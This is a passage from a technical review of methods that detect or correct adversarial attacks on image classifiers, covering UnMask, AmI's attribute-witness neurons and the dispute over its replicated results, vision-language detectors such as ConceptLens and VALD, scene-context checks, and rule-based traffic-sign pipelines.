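The proof shows how to build $g$. Given a possibly attacked image $x'$, $g$ first runs $f$ and outputs the label from $f$ if $f$ accepts $x'$. If $f$ rejects $x'$, $g$ searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that $f$ accepts, and outputs that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and $f$ accepts $x$. The search might find another image $x''$ first, but $x''$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. By the triangle inequality, $x''$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so if $f$ accepts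 $x''$, its label must be correct.

$g$ is impractical because it has to search too many images. For a detector robust up to an L-infinity distance of 8, it would have to consider every way of changing each pixel value by up to 4. With nine options for each of the 150,528 values in an ordinary colour image, the number of candidates has more than 140,000 digits. A faster, gradient-based search might work in some cases, but it could miss the images that matter, so the guarantee would be lost. Robust detection therefore implies that the information needed for correction exists, but doesn't provide a practical way to obtain it.

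Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check claims about detectors. The detection rates claimed for most of the published detectors he examined would imply a classifier far more robust than any built at the time, which is a reason to doubt that those detectors would withstand stronger attacks.

UnMask's main result is less impressive by this measure. About 10% of benign images cause false alarms, about 3% are mislabelled before any attack, and about 3% of attacks go undetected. If those rates held for every change within an L2 distance of 300, the theorem would give a classifier that was right on at least 84% of images attacked within a distance of 150. Adversarial training already labelled 86% correctly at a distance of 300 on the same three classes, although only against two attacks. But the theorem requires the rates to hold for every image within the limit, including those designed to evade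 the detector. UnMask's rates don't meet this condition, because Freitas and colleagues tested only images designed to fool the classifier.

### Correcting labels without parts

Morimoto and colleagues also search near the flagged image, but they use the classifier's gradient to choose a direction. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image only just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes. A small push could then send it back. Their method attacks the adversarial image again, this time to make the classifier less confident in the wrong label, and outputs whichever label appears next. In the simplest version, with $x_a$ for the flagged image and $y_a$ for its label,

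$$x'_a = x_a + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a} L(\theta, x_a, y_a)\big),$$

and $\epsilon$ grows in small steps until the label changes. The method needs no part labels and no training, and it also corrected over 97% of attacked recordings in a speech recognition test, where there are no object parts to find.

Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on three image collections and seven untargeted attacks, with 1,000 successfully attacked images for each combination. It restored the correct label for at least 91% of the images in every combination. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it succeeded on 92% to 93% of images from the one-step attack and at least 98% from each of the others, including attacks that don't use gradients. For one of these, the second push was almost perpendicular to the original change instead of opposite to it, but still led back to the correct class.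 They suggest that the region of the wrong class is sometimes a narrow bulge into the region of the correct one, so an image can leave it in many directions and end up in the correct class.

They also compare their method with others that change the flagged image and classify it again. These are some of the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Correction method | One-step attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
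|---|---|---|
| Second attack, using the one-step method | 99% | 100% |
| Removing the regions that most influenced the wrong label | 58% | 94% |
| Denoising with an autoencoder | 46% | 73% |
| Blurring the whole image | 28% | 28% |
| Blacking out random pixels | 19% | 25% |
| JPEG compression | 9% | 40% |

Only the first row comes from their own experiments. They took the rest from a 2022 paper by Kao and colleagues, who used different test images and separately trained classifiers, so small differences mean little, but the large ones probably reflect a real advantage, at least on these attacks. In a separate test, Morimoto and colleagues added random noise to 25 copies of each image and took a majority vote. This restored up to 99% of labels for one attack on ImageNet, but the best amount of noise varied between datasets. The copies stayed in the wrong class if there was too little noise,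 and the classifier couldn't recognise them if there was too much.

These results are much better than UnMask's, but the attacks were also much easier to undo. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack settings imply, one iterative attack changed the ImageNet pictures by an average L2 distance of 0.235. An attack that used the full L-infinity limit of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 picture would change it by about 12, roughly fifty times as much. PGD as Freitas and colleagues describe it also keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so it can push an image far into the wrong class instead of leaving it near the boundary. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test untargeted attacks of this kind.

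Tests of targeted attacks show how the method can fail when an image ends up further from the correct class. Each attack targeted one of the classifier's second to fifth most likely classes for the original image. For one-step attacks on ImageNet, the success rate of the correction was 92% when the target was the second choice, but it fell to 39%, 25% and 16% for the third, fourth and fifth. Iterative attacks, which can find smaller changes, were easier to correct, with a success rate of 89% for the fifth choice in one case. Some corrections failed because a third class lay between the wrong class and the right one, and the second attack stopped there. Others failed because the gradient did not point toward the correct class, even though it was adjacent.

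False alarms are a bigger problem for this method than for UnMask, which can still confirm a benign image's original label, as it does for the half-hidden bird. This method treats every image it receives as mislabeled, so it changes the labels of benign images too. When Morimoto and colleagues combined it with a detector on ImageNet, up to 98% of attacked images ended up with the correct label, but only 87% to 89% of benign ones did. The detector had wrongly flagged the other benign images, so the second attack gave them wrong labels.

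The two methods also tend to fail on different attacks. UnMask can't correct an attack that turns one dog breed into another, but the second attack may only have to cross one nearby boundary to do so. An attack that turns a dog into a car might leave the image far from its original class, where a second attack could easily reach the wrong label. UnMask could still use the ears and paws to tell that the image shows an animal. The stop sign that motivates Morimoto and colleagues poses the same problem for UnMask as the dog breeds, since other road signs can have the same parts. Their method might recover the stop sign label if the original attack had stopped near the boundary, though they didn't test it on road signs.

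## Checking whether the classifier relied on recognisable attributes

UnMask compares the classifier's label with the parts in the picture, but it has no information about how the classifier chose that label. In face recognition this comparison is useless, because each class is a person and everyone has the same list of parts. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) show an attack that makes a network recognise a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley. A part extractor would find eyes, a nose and a mouth, which fit both people.

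The AmI detector needs no separate part extractor. It looks for neurons inside the face-recognition network that respond to eyes, noses and mouths, and tests whether the network's prediction depends on those neurons.

### Parts present and features used

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a bird, but only because of the blue sky behind it. A detector that checks parts would find a beak and a wing and accept the label, whereas one that could identify what the classifier relied on would flag the image.

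It is harder to establish what a classifier relied on than which parts are in the image, because annotators can outline a part, such as a beak, but can't see the classifier's reasons. Tao and colleagues hypothesise that a network recognises a benign face from attributes that people can see, such as eye colour or the shape of a nose, and an attacked face from something else.

AmI's assumption that benign predictions rely on attributes people recognise is doubtful. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these predictions also rely on patterns people don't notice. AmI can still work if benign predictions depend on visible attributes more than attacked ones do, but it then measures a difference of degree. A network may also recognise someone by their hair or the outline of their face, which are visible attributes that AmI doesn't look for.

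### Finding the neurons that respond to a nose

Tao and colleagues begin with one face, the base image, and replace its nose with noses from other people. They run the base image $x$ and each altered copy through the network and record how much the activation $a_j$, the output of neuron $j$, changes:

$$\Delta_j^{\text{swap}} = \big|a_j(x) - a_j(x_{\text{swap}})\big|.$$

A neuron is a candidate if its change is larger than the median change in its layer. They then do the reverse, pasting the base image's nose onto other people's faces, and look for neurons that stay still. The neurons that pass both tests are the nose's "attribute witnesses":

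$$W_{\text{nose}} = \big\{j : \Delta_j^{\text{swap}} > \text{median}\big\} \cap \big\{j : \Delta_j^{\text{keep}} \leq \text{median}\big\}.$$

The second test removes neurons that respond to more than the nose. A neuron sensitive to skin colour may change when the nose is replaced, but it will also change when the nose stays the same and the rest of the face is replaced. Tao and colleagues want a change in the neuron to imply a change in the nose. They can't test that directly, so they test the equivalent claim that the neuron stays the same if the nose does. They swap in real noses instead of covering the nose with a black rectangle because a person's identity depends on which nose they have rather than whether they have one.

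They repeat the procedure for the left eye, right eye and mouth, using ten photographs and a majority vote. Software outlines the features and people label the outlines. The layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons, but each attribute has fewer than 20 witnesses in every layer. Each test alone would select about half of a layer's neurons, so most neurons that react when the nose is replaced must also react when the nose is kept and the rest of the face is replaced.

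Some neurons are witnesses for more than one attribute. In one early layer, the same three neurons are the witnesses for the left eye, the right eye and the nose. Witnesses become more specialised deeper in the network, where one layer has 15 witnesses for the mouth and no other attribute shares more than two of them.

Tao and colleagues trained a small model to tell from the witnesses' activations whether an attribute was present in a picture. It was right 93.5% to 99% of the time on faces from the same dataset as its training images. A similar model that used all the neurons of a late layer was right 83% to 95.5% of the time. The witnesses clearly carry information about eyes and noses, but the test doesn't establish that the network uses this information to name the person. It also tests only whether an attribute is present, which Tao and colleagues themselves say shouldn't be a basis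 for recognising someone.

### Strengthening some neurons and weakening the rest

AmI makes a second version of the network without any further training. It runs the test image through the same layers, but changes the activations as it goes. If a neuron isn't a witness and its activation $v$ is above the witnesses' mean $\mu$ in that layer, AmI reduces it:

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}} \cdot v.$$

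It increases the activation of every witness:

$$v' = \epsilon \cdot v + \Big(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\Big) \cdot v.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in the layer and $\min$ is the smallest of those activations. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 60$ and $\epsilon = 1.15$, using 100 benign images to choose the strengthening values. AmI flags the image if the original network and the second version predict different people.

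With these settings, the changes in a single layer are small. A non-witness two standard deviations above the mean loses 2% of its activation, and a witness three standard deviations above the minimum has its activation multiplied by 1.20. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens witnesses more, and at $\beta = 5$ the multiplier for the same witness is 1.60. Since AmI has no threshold on a score, $\beta$ largely serves the purpose that the threshold $t$ serves in UnMask.

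Weakening also includes an operation that isn't in the formula. In the pooling layers, AmI trims the edges of the non-witnesses' feature maps and stretches what remains back to full size. For example, it cuts two rows or columns from each side of a 28 by 28 map, leaving 24 by 24 values, then stretches the map back to 28 by 28. Nearly all the neurons are non-witnesses, so this is close to zooming in slightly on everything the network has detected. Tao and colleagues didn't test weakening without this zoom, so some of AmI's success may come from it.

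### Detection rates and ablations

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, with 100 adversarial images for each of seven attacks. Two of the attacks were visible, one adding a patch to the image and the other a pair of patterned glasses. The other five were three variants of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method and a many-step version of that method. They ran each targeted attack with two choices of wrong person, making 12 tests in all.

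AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average and flagged 9.91% of benign faces. On 1,000 random photographs from another collection, CelebA, it flagged 8.97%. These rates are close to UnMask's main result, though the task and attacks were different. The comparison method was feature squeezing, which smooths an image or reduces its colour depth, then checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

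Ablations, which are tests with one component removed, show where the performance comes from. The averages below cover the 12 tests.

| Version | False-positive rate | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 9.91% | 94% | 85% |
| Witnesses chosen by swapping only | 20.41% | 95% | 76% |
| Witnesses chosen by keeping only | 30.61% | 90% | 69% |
| Weakening only | 7.87% | 89% | 71% |
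| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 58% | 8% |
| Nose witnesses left out | 27.41% | 93% | 78% |
| Feature squeezing | 23.32% | 55% | 20% |

The two-way matching reduces false alarms but hardly changes detection. With only one of the tests, too many neurons count as witnesses, and strengthening them all makes the second version misidentify benign faces.

The same thing happens when AmI has too few witnesses. When Tao and colleagues left out each attribute in turn, the detection rate usually fell by less than five percentage points, so they called AmI robust to the choice of attributes. But the false-positive rate rose to at least 18% every time, and to 27.41% without the nose.

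NeurIPS 2018 reviewers asked how to choose the attributes for a new task, and why ten photographs were enough. One pointed out that eyes, noses and mouths occupy separate regions, while glasses and beards overlap with other features and would be much harder to swap. Tao and colleagues note that AmI also caught attacks on faces with glasses or beards, but they don't explain how to find the neurons for such attributes. The same reviewer asked why strengthening alone caught only 8% to 19% of the patch and glasses attacks if what matters is the balance between witnesses and other neurons, and the published paper doesn't explain this.

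### Would disturbing any neurons do as well?

Choosing the witnesses badly produced many more false alarms but let few extra attacks through. This suggests that almost any disturbance changes the labels of attacked images, whether or not it involves a recognisable attribute such as a nose.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, found such an effect without using recognisable attributes. They made 500 copies of a network, inverted the activations of a few random neurons in each, and kept only copies that retained at least 90% of the original accuracy. They counted how often a copy gave an image a different label. On CIFAR-10, at the middle of three mutation rates, the label changed 5% of the time for benign images that the original network had classified correctly, and 22% to 48% of the time for adversarial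 images, depending on the attack. Their explanation is that most attacked images lie near the boundary between two classes, and altering the network moves the boundary.

Unaltered images that the network had misclassified were fragile too, and changed label 32% of the time, so the signal seems to identify unstable labels in general. If AmI relies on the same signal, a disagreement between its two versions needn't mean that the original network ignored the nose.

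Wang and colleagues worked with handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, so their results may not carry over to faces. They also needed many copies per image, 86 on average for CIFAR-10, to detect 90.6% of attacks, while AmI uses one altered version. Strengthening attribute neurons in particular may well help. Tao and colleagues could have measured how much by strengthening the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer and comparing the detection and false-positive rates, but they report no such test.

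### The dispute over AmI's results

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reported that AmI detected 0% of untargeted attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini also objected that Tao and colleagues never state how large a change AmI should withstand. They told him privately that they had meant an L-infinity limit of 0.01, which is about 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 255 and a third of the usual limit.

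Ma and colleagues then reran both studies in 2023. They found that AmI's results depend heavily on its settings, and that with a different choice it did detect Carlini's attack. Two of them followed this up. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could match the published detection rates only by tuning $\beta$ to the attack:

| Attack | Published | Rerun with $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matches the published rate |
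|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| One-step | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Many-step | 90% | 61% | 14 |

An operator doesn't know which attack is coming, so can't choose $\beta$ to suit it. Ma and Ye infer that Tao and colleagues must have adjusted $\beta$ without saying so. That is possible, but Ma and Ye were free to choose $\beta$ for every attack, so it isn't surprising that they could match every figure. Differences in software might also explain the gap, because Ma and Ye found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and deep learning framework. In their small comparison, AmI caught none of four adversarial images on Linux with one framework and two of four on a Mac with another. The original network's answers sometimes differed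 as well.

The 2023 study is an incomplete reply to Carlini because it doesn't report false positives at the new setting. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more in every image, so the two versions disagree more often on both benign and adversarial images. A detection rate of 100% could mean that AmI became better at recognising attacks, or that it flagged nearly everything.

The 2025 follow-up contains the missing counts, though Ma and Ye don't calculate rates from them. They used Carlini's published code to make 6,705 attacked images and sorted the results by whether each version of the network was right and whether the two agreed. The run with $\beta = 60$ covered only 4,264 of the images.

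| Setting | Correctly labelled images flagged | Misclassified images flagged | Misclassified images that the second version got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 60$ | 10 of 4,251 | 10 of 13 | 4 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 4,948 of 5,385 | 1,320 of 1,320 | 0 |

With $\beta = 5$, AmI caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the network, but it also flagged 92% of those that hadn't. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would have caught about 1,213 of the 1,320. Ma and Ye count an image as benign if the original network identifies the person correctly, so by their definition 92% is the false-positive rate. But these benign images are failed attacks, which may lie closer to a class boundary than untouched faces, so the rate on ordinary photographs could be lower.

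The row for $\beta = 60$ is hard to compare with the other row. The original network doesn't depend on $\beta$, so it should misclassify the same images in both runs. If the images were the same, the 2,441 missing from the $\beta = 60$ run included 1,307 of the 1,320 that the network misclassified. The detection rate at $\beta = 60$ is therefore based on only 13 images, three of which AmI missed.

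In the same row, AmI also flagged only 0.2% of correctly labelled images at $\beta = 60$, far below the published 9.91%. The detection rates in the rerun were also far below the published ones, so AmI seems to have disturbed the network less than in the original experiments. A value of $\beta$ between 5 and 60 might bring both rates close to the published ones. Checking this would require measuring false positives on clean photographs at values such as 8 and 19, where the published detection rates reappear, but neither the 2023 study nor the follow-up does so. In the follow-up, Ma and Ye rightly argue that researchers should report false positives, but they also claim that the original AmI test contained only adversarial images. Tao and colleagues did test benign faces, and the 9.91% and 8.97% come from those tests.

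### Reading the attributes directly

More recent work measures how clearly a network represents each attribute, instead of altering the neurons and checking whether the label changes. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small model to read scores for named concepts, such as "beard" or "eyes", from a network's internal layers. A score near 0 means the concept is clearly absent, a score near 1 means it is clearly present, and a score near 0.5 means the layer is ambiguous. They use the entropy of an image's scores to measure overall ambiguity, and flag the image if it is too high.

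On CelebA, where the classifier only labelled faces as male or female, the method detected attacked images with an AUC of 0.974 on one network and 0.940 on another. Feature squeezing scored 0.622 and 0.570. The method also worked on ImageNet, with AUCs of 0.948 and 0.869. But Ding and colleagues tested detection only against the one-step attack, so their results don't show how the concept scores would behave under a many-step attack. The signal is also inconsistent. In two early layers of one ImageNet network, attacked images had clearer concept scores than benign ones, so a detector that used those layers would have to reverse its rule.

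They also tested more directly than AmI does whether a network uses particular attributes. When a network had labelled a man as a woman, they raised the internal scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, rebuilt the layer's activations from the new scores and ran the rest of the network. This often corrected the label, and lowering the same scores often corrected the opposite mistake. These results are good evidence that the network can use the named attributes, but weaker evidence about what it relied on in any one photograph before the edit.

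### Why disagreement doesn't supply the right label

When AmI raises an alarm, the original network and the second version have given the same face different names. In the follow-up, the second version's name was a poor correction. At $\beta = 60$ there were 20 alarms. The original network was right in ten of them, the second version in four, and neither in six. At $\beta = 5$ there were 6,268 alarms, and the second version was never right. An operator who always switched to its answer would have replaced 4,948 correct names with wrong ones.

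The second version has the same weights as the original and receives the same altered pixels, so it can't independently confirm who is in the picture. Strengthening and weakening can move the result away from the original answer, but they don't guide it towards the right person, and a network that recognises more than 2,500 people can give many wrong answers. The second attack that Morimoto and colleagues use for correction also disturbs the classifier's answer, but the gradient gives it a direction. UnMask can compare the parts it finds with every class's list, whereas AmI has no description of what each person's nose looks like.

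Even with a better pair of classifiers, a detector would still have to choose between them when they disagree. In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) compare an image's internal representation with the average for each class using two measures, one sensitive to many small shifts and the other to a few large ones. They prove that if the classes are far enough apart and certain other conditions hold, no sufficiently small change can make both measures favour the same wrong class. Under those conditions, an attack that fools one measure must make the two disagree. The other measure may still favour the right class, but the detector can't tell which one does, so it raises an alarm and gives no label.

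Tramèr's theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because the classifier it describes has to search through nearby images and doesn't choose between two conflicting answers. The concept edits repair labels but don't remove the difficulty either, because Ding and colleagues raised the beard score for men and lowered it for women, which required knowing the correct label beforehand.

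## Checking a prediction against text descriptions, scene context and rules

UnMask's parts lists and outlined training images take a lot of work to make. Other detectors also rely on the assumption that a correct label agrees with the picture, but they use text, the surrounding scene or written rules as evidence.

### Scoring an image against a sentence

A vision-language model such as CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the other turns a sentence $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length. The model learns from captioned photographs to make the two lists point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image. Their similarity is

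$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(t)\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

If an attack makes the protected classifier label a bicycle as a bird, a detector can use a model trained on captioned images to score how well the photograph matches the text "this is an image of a bird", and raise an alarm if the score is too low. Nobody has to decide which parts a bird has, because the model has already learned what birds look like. However, a low score doesn't show why the image and label don't match, whereas UnMask can report that it found wheels and no beak.

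### Testing the class name

Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, use this kind of comparison in a detector called ConceptLens. It runs on ALBEF, a vision-language model trained on 14.1 million images, and puts the label from the attacked classifier into a sentence. It then takes three kinds of measurement:

- the similarity between the image and the sentence
- the probability ALBEF gives to the class name when that word is hidden and ALBEF has to guess it from the image and the rest of the sentence
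- a map of how strongly ALBEF connects the class name with each region of the image.

ConceptLens combines these measurements into a vector $v$ and calculates how far it is from those of benign images:

$$D(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for benign images, and $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. A large distance raises an alarm. Like UnMask, ConceptLens doesn't train on adversarial images.

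Chang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and repeated the test with BLIP, another vision-language model, in place of ALBEF. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks both search for very small changes to an image that alter the predicted label.

| Attack | Detected, ALBEF | False positives, ALBEF | Detected, BLIP | False positives, BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, L-infinity 8 | 100% | 1% | 99.5% | 1% |
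| PGD, L-infinity 8 | 93% | 1% | 99.5% | 1.5% |
| PGD, L-infinity 16 | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Three pixels changed | 90% | 0.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 66% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 1% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1% |

The false-positive rates are low but imprecise. Chang and colleagues describe test sets of 500 images, but they report a rate of 52.5%, which is impossible with 500 images. All the rates fit a test set of 200, so a false-positive rate of 1% probably means two images, and the true rate could plausibly be above 3%. They also define the false-positive rate as the share of attacked images that pass as benign. The reported figures can't fit that definition, because ConceptLens missed almost half of the DeepFool images at a reported rate of 0.5%. They are probably the usual false-positive rates, the share of benign images flagged as attacked.

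With ALBEF, ConceptLens caught DeepFool images least often. This is odd because DeepFool barely changes the picture, so the original object should still be easy to recognise and the wrong label easy to contradict. Chang and colleagues suggest that only larger changes alter the meaning of the image. If so, the ALBEF version partly detects damage to the image rather than a wrong label. The BLIP results suggest that a better model can also detect the wrong label itself. To separate the two signals, researchers could pair unaltered images with wrong labels and measure how often ConceptLens flags them.

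Chang and colleagues also tested whether a fuller description helps. For the class "airplane", they compared the plain class name with a sentence that added the sky and another that added the sky, wings and body. With each of the three, the method detected at least 99.5% of the one-step and PGD images. For the three-pixel attack, the detection rate fell from 97.5% with the plain name to 95.5% when the sky was added and 89% when the wings and body were added too. The main exception was DeepFool, for which the rate rose from 76% to 81.5% with the longest sentence. They conclude that the plain class name works best and that extra descriptions bring no significant gain.

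Their explanation is that pictures of the same class can differ more in such details than an attacked picture differs from its original. For example, an aeroplane on a runway may have little sky around it. Wings, a body and sky also fit birds, so these words do little to rule out a bird, one of the classes most likely to be confused with an aeroplane. The test covered only one class, and more distinctive parts might have helped more.

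In another experiment, Chang and colleagues studied images of aeroplanes that a classifier labelled "bird" after a one-step attack. ALBEF's probabilities for the words "body" and "sky" shifted more than its probability for "airplane", and the researchers infer that the classifier relied heavily on the body and the sky. But these probabilities show how the altered pixels affect ALBEF, a separate model. They are only indirect evidence of what the classifier used, whereas AmI works with the classifier's own neurons.

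### Responses to many general prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, protect a CLIP-style classifier, which labels an image by choosing the most similar sentence from a list such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a dog". Their detector uses the same image encoder but compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

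The detector summarises the 70 similarities in 43 numbers. Of these, 28 are the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum for each group. Most of the other 15 measure whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the scores are from those of benign images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred or its contrast is adjusted. A small neural network trained on benign and adversarial images combines the 43 numbers into one score.

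One of the numbers is the entropy of the seven groups' shares of the total, $H = -\sum_k m_k \ln m_k$, which would be $\ln 7 = 1.946$ if all the shares were equal. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a value of 1.923 for one CIFAR-10 picture, and its largest share is only about one percentage point above the second largest. The detector therefore relies on small differences between nearly equal shares, which a person could hardly read as "this looks like a vehicle".

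They tested three image collections, three versions of the image encoder and five attacks. When they trained a separate detector for each attack, the AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. When they trained on PGD images and tested on the other four attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. On CIFAR-10, the detector with one version of the encoder caught 92.85% of PGD images at a false-positive rate of 5%. At these rates, if 1% of images were adversarial, about one in six flagged images would be adversarial.

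A simpler detector that used only the classifier's confidence did much worse than the response profiles on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, with AUCs of 0.583 to 0.912. On Tiny-ImageNet, another such collection, it did slightly better than the profiles against four of the five attacks with one of the encoders.

At the same 5% false-positive rate, the group statistics alone caught 74.1% of the PGD images. Adding the measures of stability under small image changes raised this to 88.25%, so much of the performance comes from the instability of attacked images rather than the meaning of the prompts.

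In a separate test, the attacks also took the detector into account. The detector's average AUC over three attacks was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, still higher than that of the four other detectors tested.

None of the 43 numbers depends on the classifier's label. The prompts have meanings, but the method doesn't check whether that label matches the picture.

### Comparing several captions of one image

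Vision-language models that write captions have no fixed list of classes, so a detector can't look up what a label should entail. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) instead compares the model's descriptions of ten altered copies of the image, made by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. If the image encoder represents the copies much like the original, the system accepts the image. About 95% of benign images pass this check. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the original and each copy. If the captions differ too much, a language model that doesn't see the image merges the details that most of the captions agree on.

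The system flagged 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked images and 4% to 7% of benign ones, depending on the captioning model and the attack. It also restored most of the caption quality lost to the attacks. Kadvil and colleagues scored captions by their similarity to ones written by people. For the LLaVA model, one attack lowered the average score from 0.722 to 0.268, and the merged captions raised it to 0.716.

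How the copies are altered affects how well the defence works. One of the attacks includes random cropping, so its images resist cropping. Against that attack, using only cropped copies gave a score of 0.359, compared with 0.360 without a defence, while masking pixels raised the score to 0.687. Merging the captions also fails if most of them contain the same error. After heavy noise was added to a picture of two motorcycles, most captions included a third motorcycle, and so did the merged caption.

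### Objects that don't fit the scene

Road signs with the same parts may still tend to stand in different surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stop sign at a junction, near a stop line, a zebra crossing and street names. If an attack changes the label to "speed limit", that label doesn't fit the surroundings.

Their detector, SCEME, protects Faster R-CNN, a network that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then names the object in each. SCEME processes an image as follows:

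1. It links each region to all the others and to the scene as a whole.
2. It updates each region's features with information from the rest of the scene, and records how much of the old information it kept.
3. It combines the region's original features with this record to make a context profile.
4. It passes the profile to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Each class has its own autoencoder, trained on benign profiles, and SCEME uses the one for the predicted class.
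5. It flags the region if the rebuilt profile differs too much from the original.

A region labelled "speed limit" goes to an autoencoder that has learned what usually surrounds speed limit signs. The training data are photographs with a box and a class name for each object, which object detectors need anyway.

Li and colleagues altered one object or background region at a time. When the attack changed an object's label, the AUC was 0.938 on PASCAL VOC and 0.959 on COCO, a collection with more objects per picture. They also attacked 1,000 stop signs and measured the detection rate at several false-positive rates:

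| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| SCEME, region features only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME, full context profile | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

The explicit context helps most when few false alarms are acceptable. The version in the middle row also uses some context, because a region's features contain some information about its surroundings. A simpler method that checked only which kinds of object usually appear together had an AUC of 0.675 on PASCAL VOC and 0.605 on COCO against the same label-changing attack. Which objects appear together is therefore weak evidence without their appearance, size and position.

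These false-positive rates are per region, so the rate per image is higher. If each image had 50 regions and each region independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of benign images would have at least one false alarm. Regions overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Context can also mislead the detector. In one picture, an attack makes the network mislabel a horse, and SCEME also flags the unattacked person beside it because the horse's wrong label changed the context used to check the person. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happens.

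An unusual but genuine scene could cause a false alarm. For example, the classifier might correctly read a speed limit sign next to a zebra crossing, but the autoencoder may rebuild the profile badly because its training data included few such signs beside crossings. Li and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, and a false-positive rate averaged over ordinary photographs is a poor guide to rare scenes. For a driverless car, a correct label may matter most in rare scenes, such as a sofa on a motorway.

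### Rules that can overrule the classifier

Traffic signs follow published designs, so a defender can write down what each one should look like. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combine a sign classifier with separate models that recognise shapes, colours and contents. Their system, KEMLP, connects these models to the label through two kinds of rule:

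- A preventative rule states what the label requires, for example that a stop sign must be an octagon.
- A permissive rule states what is enough for the label, for example that a sign with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign.

For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the sign is a stop sign, KEMLP gives each answer $o$ the probability

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}\{o = s_*\} + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i \Rightarrow o\} + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}\{o \Rightarrow s_j\}\Big).$$

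Here $s_*$ is the protected classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers of the models behind the permissive and preventative rules, the $w$ terms are weights learned from data, and $b_o$ is a starting bias. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so an answer gains a rule's weight if it doesn't break the rule.

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a rectangular speed limit sign as a stop sign. With invented weights and no bias, the vote might be:

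| Evidence | Weight | Added to "stop" | Added to "not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answer is "stop" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The shape model finds no octagon | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The text model finds no word "STOP" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 3 |

The missing word doesn't favour either answer, because the permissive rule only covers signs that have it. "Not stop" wins with a probability of $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2.5})$, or 62%. The label "stop" also breaks the octagon rule, which is enough to raise an alarm. If that rule had a weight of 1, "stop" would win the vote by 2.5 to 2, so the rule would still flag the error but would be too weak to correct it.

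Rejecting "stop" doesn't identify the correct sign. For that, the system needs rules for every class and has to choose the class with the most support. Gürel and colleagues tested such a system on 12 types of German traffic sign, and report how often it gave the correct label, not detection or false-positive rates. These are the results for an ordinary classifier under L-infinity attacks:

| Limit | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
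|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

The attacker in this test had full access to the classifier but did not directly attack the models behind the rules. The falling accuracy in the last column therefore suggests that larger changes to the image transferred to those models, as they did to UnMask's part extractor.

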